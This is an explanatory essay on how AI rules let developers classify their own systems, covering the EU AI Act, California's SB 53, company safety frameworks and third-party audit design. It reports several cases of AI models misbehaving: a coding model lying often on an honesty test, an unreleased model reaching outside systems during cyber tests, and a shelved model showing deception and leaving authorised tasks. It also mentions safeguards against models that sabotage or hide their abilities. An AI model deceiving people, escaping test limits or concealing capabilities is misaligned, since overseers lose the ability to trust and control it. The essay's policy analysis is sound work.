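AI rules rely on both kinds of judgement. A provider that reports how accurately its CV ranker scores applicants is like a bank. It can choose flattering test data, but someone with enough applications and hiring outcomes could check the result. A provider that calls its CV organiser a "preparatory task" is more like a fund manager, because the dispute is about what the term covers. Fund managers had to publish their funds' holdings, so an investor or a journalist could look for an oil company in a dark green fund, but the public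 has nothing comparable to check for an exempt CV tool.

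## How developers of the most capable models set their own thresholds

The developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, write most of their own categories, whereas fund managers had to fit their products into categories that legislators had written, however loosely. Each developer sets levels of dangerous capability in its own safety framework, then tests its models and announces which level they have reached.

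The EU and California both regulate large AI developers, but neither sets the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The EU uses a computing threshold to decide which developers must manage large-scale risks, and California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What the law settles

A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The AI Act presumes that such a model carries *systemic risk*, a risk of very large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission and meet extra duties to assess and reduce the risk.

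Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach the threshold of 10²⁵ after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The developer does this calculation itself, but an inspector with the records could repeat it. Because the threshold is precise, developers also know where to stop. A developer that ended training on day eleven would stay just outside the presumption, although the Commission can designate a smaller model anyway.

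A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether the argument succeeds. The maker of a CV organiser, by contrast, can exempt its own tool and face any objections later. The developer would also be arguing about a disputed term. Khutsishvili (2025) points out in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities" although researchers and regulators still disagree about what the term covers. She thinks this treats risk as a property of the model and neglects how people use it.

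California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage to property (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor because a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed.

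Legislators took this design from the industry. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the main American developers promised governments that they would keep to theirs. California and New York then wrote laws that require frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires them too. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the result as legislation that adds legal weight to voluntary frameworks but leaves the content and the checking to the companies. Legislators adopted the companies' procedure openly and within about two years, whereas judges in Edelman's employment cases came to accept employers' procedures over decades.

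They had a reasonable case for doing so, because the companies best understood the technology, which was changing faster than a statute could. But the penalty, which Gallagher puts at a maximum of $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size. In the earlier model of incentives, a developer that would lose more than that by postponing a release gains from one violation even if the state is certain to catch it and win. Repeated violations, lawsuits and bad publicity would raise the cost.

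### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose final text came out in July 2025, asks for more than SB 53 does. A developer that signs it has to identify and analyse its models' systemic risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office for each model. It covers four kinds of risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
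- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over a model

The code also tells developers to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published a legal analysis of how developers should interpret these duties, with a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibility. Such checklists could limit how far companies' own interpretations spread, but each developer still defines its risk levels and decides what risk it will accept.

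A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not give the developer the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The AI Office could therefore accept that a developer had followed the code and still find that it had breached the Act. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

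### Whether a model counts as new

Developers update their models often, so every framework needs a rule for when to test again. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

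When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. She writes from the Midas Project's side, and Google's further evaluations may have been thorough. But during that week, the public could see only the old model's results.

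A company can also decide that a threshold does not apply to a particular kind of model. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

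OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and EU rules, is more explicit. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk report. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code. The one-month exception lets OpenAI avoid writing a report it would soon replace. But each exception depends on OpenAI's own judgment of how much a model has changed or how soon the next one will be ready.

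### What a test has to show

An inspector can count the operations used to train a model, but nobody can directly measure whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers therefore run *proxy* tests, which measure a related ability that is easier to test and should accompany the dangerous one. OpenAI warns that these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot prove that a model has one. It makes the final decision through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

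When the evidence is unclear, a model's classification depends on how the company resolves its doubts. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. In February 2026 it classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity for this reason, and acknowledged in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

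The same month, Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate much of its AI research, but decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold, so the decision may have changed little in practice.

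Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research also depends heavily on how "progress" is defined. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it set the threshold at the point where AI compressed two years of earlier progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the models' progress or the researchers' productivity. In April the company confirmed that it meant the models' progress.

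Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale must grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. If AI doubles researchers' output, but this doubles only the progress in algorithms, algorithms become nine times as efficient while computing power still triples, and the scale grows 9 × 3 = 27 times. Progress is then one and a half times the normal rate, so a company whose threshold is doubled productivity would declare it met well before one whose threshold is doubled progress.

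The July 2026 version counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or *expects* doubled progress and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its own estimate five days earlier. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

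The two November findings are compatible, because well-specified tasks are only part of what Anthropic's threshold covers. The sequence suggests that an evaluator with access to internal data can challenge a company's account of itself in a way that outsiders cannot. METR may not have caused the declaration, though, since Anthropic may already have been preparing it. Readers cannot repeat METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

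### What safeguard a level requires

OpenAI chose the stricter label for GPT-5.3-Codex, rating it "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, that rating calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project then complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

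OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed and thought the wording was clear. Two other critics of the company, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

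OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model posed a high cyber risk, but assumed that it did. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but for that ability it relied on proxies and its experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it. That conclusion made the safeguards unnecessary. The proxies may well have supported that conclusion, though the Midas Project argues that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

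Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. If judges applied this idea to SB 53, a developer would gain nothing from vague wording in its own framework, but such wording would protect the developer if they accepted its reading. California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating the complaint, which remains an allegation.

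SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could have added the words "in conjunction with" to its framework a month earlier and then released the same model with the same safeguards. The Midas Project's complaint would have had little basis, although the public would have been no safer.

### Which text binds, and who can change it

In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in effect and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also keeps two documents. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law.

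| Document | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company's own approach to the most serious risks |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Its framework under SB 53, and the public summary of its framework under the EU code |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary policy on catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Its framework under SB 53 |

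A company can have legitimate reasons to keep its own safety policy separate from its legal compliance framework. Anthropic's policy addresses harms on the scale of a threat to human existence, while SB 53 starts at 50 deaths. A company might also set itself more ambitious goals if missing one did not break the law. But a regulator may be able to enforce only the less demanding document. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

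OpenAI's newer framework has a similar gap. It describes three tiers of cyber risk, the highest of which includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, suited to the model and how OpenAI releases it. The framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to make under this framework, because critics would have to show that a safeguard was inappropriate rather than missing.

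OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework and decides which are required, and no outside body has to approve the changes. Material changes go to a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were already in place. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development if it could not provide those safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

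Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such promises were meant to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. But he says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Even so, his account from inside a company describes the incentive that the earlier model predicts, because a high label would have meant stopping work while competitors carried on.

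An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Anthropic also argues in its policy that a pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe by leaving the least careful developers in the lead. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Critics say Anthropic removed the one commitment that would have required a sacrifice.

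Companies can more easily admit that they have met a risk threshold when the consequences are weaker. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, its policy called for stronger security projects, detailed logs of AI development and an outside review of its risk report, but not a pause. Under the old policy, the same declaration might have stopped a product, so the company would have had much more reason to delay making it. Regulators therefore can't treat a company's willingness to declare thresholds met as proof that the thresholds protect anyone.

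Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened oversight. In April, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal shareholder structure, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company logs each revision, so outsiders can at least see what it changed.

### OpenAI's decisions after the July incident

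In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the "Critical" level, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards in place before continuing to develop a model at that level. The founder of the Midas Project agreed with Calvin. If they were right, a model used only internally had crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready.

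OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was tightening controls on its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It was also preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework needed rewriting because it did not anticipate a model breaking out of its tests, though changing a rule just after a possible breach can look self-serving. The pause was also a real sacrifice for OpenAI.

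The clearest case of a company acting against its commercial interest came in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model had reportedly shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

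The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release, at least for a while, without an order from a regulator. It is weaker evidence of how often they should have stopped one. Outsiders usually learn that a model failed only if the company or a journalist tells them, and they cannot see whether a model that passed would have failed a stricter test. A shelved model may also have been commercially disappointing, although nothing in the report suggests that this one was.

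### Who writes the standards for the auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and behaviour, a team that tests whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements.

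In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and they will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

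An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That might be useful if the auditor points out weaknesses in a draft. But an auditor who helps write a standard is less likely to criticise it later, and the company that hires the auditor also sets its own minimum.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. OpenAI has separately promised to develop industry-led standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. If Congress did so after several years of industry practice, it would probably start from what the six companies had written, as California started from their frameworks.

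Anthropic signed the accord, but in its own policy it recommends a stronger approach, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that independent standards bodies or auditors could do this until governments set up such a process.

Gallagher compares this with corporate accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the American rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. She thinks an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is easy to meet. But the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that laws like SB 53 are right not to prescribe best practices, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define them.

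Lehman Brothers used one of the Board's accounting standards to hide its debts, so having independent authors write the standards would not end creative compliance. But Valukas could compare Lehman's treatment of its repos with a standard that Lehman had not written and could not revise. Auditors who start work under the accord in January will check each company against minimum standards that the company adopted itself.

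## Which checks keep self-classification accurate

In the earlier model, a firm gains from choosing a low category when the compliance cost it saves (C) is greater than the chance of inspection (p) times the chance that the inspector rejects its reading of the rules (q) times the fine (F). A check on self-classification works by changing one or more of these four values. It should not deter honest firms from using the low category when it is correct, since nobody gains from putting harmless products in the strict one.

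### Registers and random inspections

A public register raises p by showing authorities which tools exist. If firms also have to publish the reasons for their classification, the register can raise q. A campaigner who reads that a CV tool "only prepares applications" can check the vendor's website for a "top 5" list of candidates and send the authority a screenshot.

But providers will not register tools that they think are off the list of sensitive uses. Inspectors could look for such tools by checking the exhibitors at a recruitment trade fair against the database and questioning the vendors that are missing from it.

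Random inspection raises p for all firms, including those that never attract a complaint, and may require relatively few inspections. The Commission estimated that at most 1,485 companies would register exempt systems. Suppose each has one tool and faces a €40,000 compliance cost and a possible €1 million fine, as in the earlier example. Under a clear rule, authorities would have to inspect about 60 tools (4%) to make a wrong label unprofitable. If inspectors would reject a doubtful reading only one time in four, they would have to inspect about 240 (16%), or roughly nine per member state.

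These numbers hold only if a fine always follows. If authorities must show that a provider meant to get around the rules, and succeed in one case out of five, the average fine falls to €200,000. The share they have to inspect then rises to 20% under the clear rule and 80% under the ambiguous one. Inspectors also have to test the tool, because its file will usually support the category the firm chose. New York City's officials missed most of the potential breaches that the state's auditors found at the same companies.

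### Auditors in Gujarat

If an outside body assigns the risk category, the firm no longer makes that choice, but a firm that hires the body can pick a lenient one. The strongest evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit from a certified private firm, which measures their air and water pollution in three seasons. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

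Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
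3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

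Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their boilers, but engineers who re-checked the plants found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without being suspiciously low. The engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

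The new rules cut that share to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant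 exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

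### What AI audits could copy

Random assignment and central payment do not depend on physical measurements, so regulators could use them for AI audits with little change. New York employers choose and pay their bias auditors, and the companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated companies for longer than a year, because auditors need time to learn how such companies work.

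Repeating the auditor's measurement is harder, but it would work for New York's impact ratios. A second auditor could recalculate them from the same records and catch a colleague who had guessed applicants' sex. Researchers could also look for suspicious clustering, such as many published ratios between 0.80 and 0.85, which would resemble the Gujarat readings that sat just below the limit.

Whether a CV organiser "materially influences" hiring is a legal judgement that no instrument can measure. If an authority asked two lawyers and they disagreed, it would not know which one was wrong. Assessors paid for agreeing with each other would learn to give the usual answer, which would make the industry's reading of the rule harder to challenge.

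An authority could get around part of this problem by planting cases whose answer it knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes what the monitor is watching and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI authority could commission an organiser that sorts applicants by a hidden score, send it to several assessors as an ordinary product, and stop using any who miss the score. This would test whether assessors look properly, but not how well they judge borderline tools.

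The authority could also ask assessors to measure facts that bear on the legal question, such as the share of interviewed applicants who came from the first page of search results. Two assessors with the same logs should get the same number, even if they disagree about what it means.

### Capping the reward for a low category

Lawmakers can also limit how much a favourable classification saves, as the output floor does for banks' risk models. For AI, they could require providers of exempt tools to keep some of the strict duties, such as a yearly accuracy test. If this left €25,000 of the €40,000 cost in place, a provider could save at most €15,000 by exempting its tool. The share of tools that authorities must inspect under the ambiguous rule would then fall from 16% to 6%, without anyone having to settle what the rule means.

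The drawback is that providers of harmless tools also bear the cost. A vendor that removes the scores from its ranker, a change the law should encourage, would save less by doing so. Some providers would also switch to arguing, at an earlier step, that their tool is not on the list or is not an AI system.

Lawmakers can also narrow the gap by making the strict category cheaper to comply with. If a simpler quality management system cost a start-up half of CEPS's lower estimate of €193,000, the chance of inspection needed to keep the start-up honest under a clear rule would fall from 19% to just under 10%.

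### Rulings on borderline cases

When an authority answers questions quickly, q moves to zero or one. If it decides that a searchable database with sorted results is high-risk and publishes the decision, every vendor of such a product knows that an inspector will reject the favourable reading. In the example, the share of tools that must be inspected drops from 16% to 4%. If it decides that the database is not high-risk, cautious firms can stop carrying out duties that never applied to them.

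Firms choose which questions to ask, though, and they describe the product. Providers with a sympathetic case will apply and those that expect a "high-risk" ruling will not, so the published rulings could lean towards exemption even if each is right. McBarnet's warning about precise rules also applies, because designers can learn from each ruling where the line is. An authority can reduce these problems by choosing some cases itself and by making a ruling lapse if the product or its marketing changes.

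### Firms that report their own mistakes

Suppose the software company hires a lawyer who realises that its "exempt" tool is high-risk. If the company tells the authority, it has to pay the compliance cost, C, and perhaps the fine. If it stays silent, it faces only the expected fine, p × q × F. A promise not to fine firms that come forward makes reporting cheaper, but a firm that cares only about money will still report only when C is less than p × q × F, the same condition under which it would have complied in the first place. Protection from fines therefore helps most with honest mistakes, and it must be backed by inspections.

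In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. The violations firms disclosed were typically minor, more often reporting failures than excess emissions. Firms were also more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which firms keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to keep it, although they had the most to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that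 self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

In the simple model, the probability of a fine (p) and its size (F) are interchangeable, since doubling either one doubles the expected fine. The study suggests that real firms respond to them differently. Frequent inspections may teach managers what the regulator expects and reassure them that competitors are not getting away with doing less, while a promise made under threat may only be a way to end an investigation. The data are observational, and regulators do not choose at random which firms to watch. An expert interviewed for *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's magazine article about the study, points out that large penalties still matter, and the dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have understood this.

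### Complaints

Complaints can direct inspectors to tools that are hurting someone, which random selection cannot do. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs" on companies. The Austrian group noyb did this when it wrote to hundreds of websites about their cookie banners.

Applicants have a harder time noticing a problem than website visitors do, because they usually can't see the tool. Under the AI Act, employers must tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but this duty doesn't cover exempt tools. A wrong exemption therefore also removes the notice that could have led to a complaint, as in New York.

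The provider's employees know more than outsiders. An engineer who has read the written assessment and worked on the ranking code can immediately see any contradiction between the two. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but a small company can often guess who made the report.

### The case for light checks

Strict checks cost money whether or not they find anything. If a two-person company earns €60,000 a year from a CV organiser, a €40,000 outside assessment would probably end the product, while a large competitor could easily afford it. Customers would have fewer tools to choose from, and the remaining ones would not necessarily be safer.

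Over-classification also diverts inspectors' attention from dangerous products. Suppose a country has 100 truly high-risk tools and an authority that can make 50 visits a year, enough to visit each tool every two years. If frightened providers also classify 400 harmless tools as high-risk, the authority can visit each tool only every ten years, unless it finds a way to tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones.

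Many firms also behave well without close supervision. The pulp mills that Gunningham and colleagues studied released much less pollution than their permits allowed. If most providers classify their tools honestly, a heavy procedure for all of them mostly burdens those who would have classified correctly anyway. Short and Toffel's finding about promises made under threat is another reason for regulators not to start with the largest fine available.

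These arguments are strong against examining every tool before sale, but weaker against random inspection, which most honest firms would never face, and against a register entry, which the Commission priced at €100. They are also weaker where the people harmed cannot see the tool and so cannot apply the pressure that kept some mills clean.

### What the AI Act has after the 2026 amendment

| Check | In the AI Act | What the July 2026 amendment did |
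|---|---|---|
| Public register | Providers of exempt systems must register them | Removed the summary of reasons |
| Inspection | Authorities can demand the assessment, test the tool and correct its category | Gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and more detailed powers |
| Outside classification | None; outside bodies check some high-risk systems but do not assign the category | Made the Commission responsible for pre-sale checks on systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment |
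| Limits on the saving | Exempt providers must write an assessment and register | Reduced the registration details, but made the strict category cheaper for small firms |
| Quick rulings | No binding advance rulings; supervised test schemes | Let the AI Office open its own scheme and made it publish enforcement decisions |
| Fines | Penalties for misclassifying a system to get around the rules | Lowered the maximum for small mid-cap companies |
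| Complaints | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority | Required prompt answers to bodies that protect fundamental rights |

The amendment most clearly weakened the register, because removing the reasons is likely to lower q. The lower maximum fine for mid-sized firms reduces F a little.

Under the original AI Act, only microenterprises, the smallest companies, could set up a simplified quality management system. The European Union has now extended this option to all small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups. Legislators presented the change as relief for business, but it also reduces what these firms save by calling a high-risk tool exempt, so they have less reason to misclassify it.

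The schemes that the Act calls *regulatory sandboxes* are the closest thing to an early ruling. A provider develops and tests its system under an authority's supervision, so it can learn before sale how officials view a borderline design. The AI Office may now run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. The company with the CV organiser would normally have to apply to a national scheme, because its product is built on another firm's language model.

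National authorities would also inspect that company, receive complaints about it and have the power to demand its assessment. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that check products. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

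By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had designated both authorities, according to the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had a bill pending, had made an announcement or had only one of the two authorities in place. Six had named neither. A designated authority may still lack staff who can test a ranking tool, so fewer than nine countries may well be ready to inspect one.

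*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, by contrast treats the member states as having complied. Both accounts can probably be right, because a government can list its existing product-safety offices before it passes the law that gives them powers under the AI Act. CMS worries that so many authorities will apply the Act inconsistently. If they did, q would depend on which office opened a provider's file, and an exemption accepted in one country might fail in another.

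The AI Office has clearer powers but few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most capable models. The amending regulation says the Commission should give the office enough permanent experts to do its work within a reasonable time, but leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.
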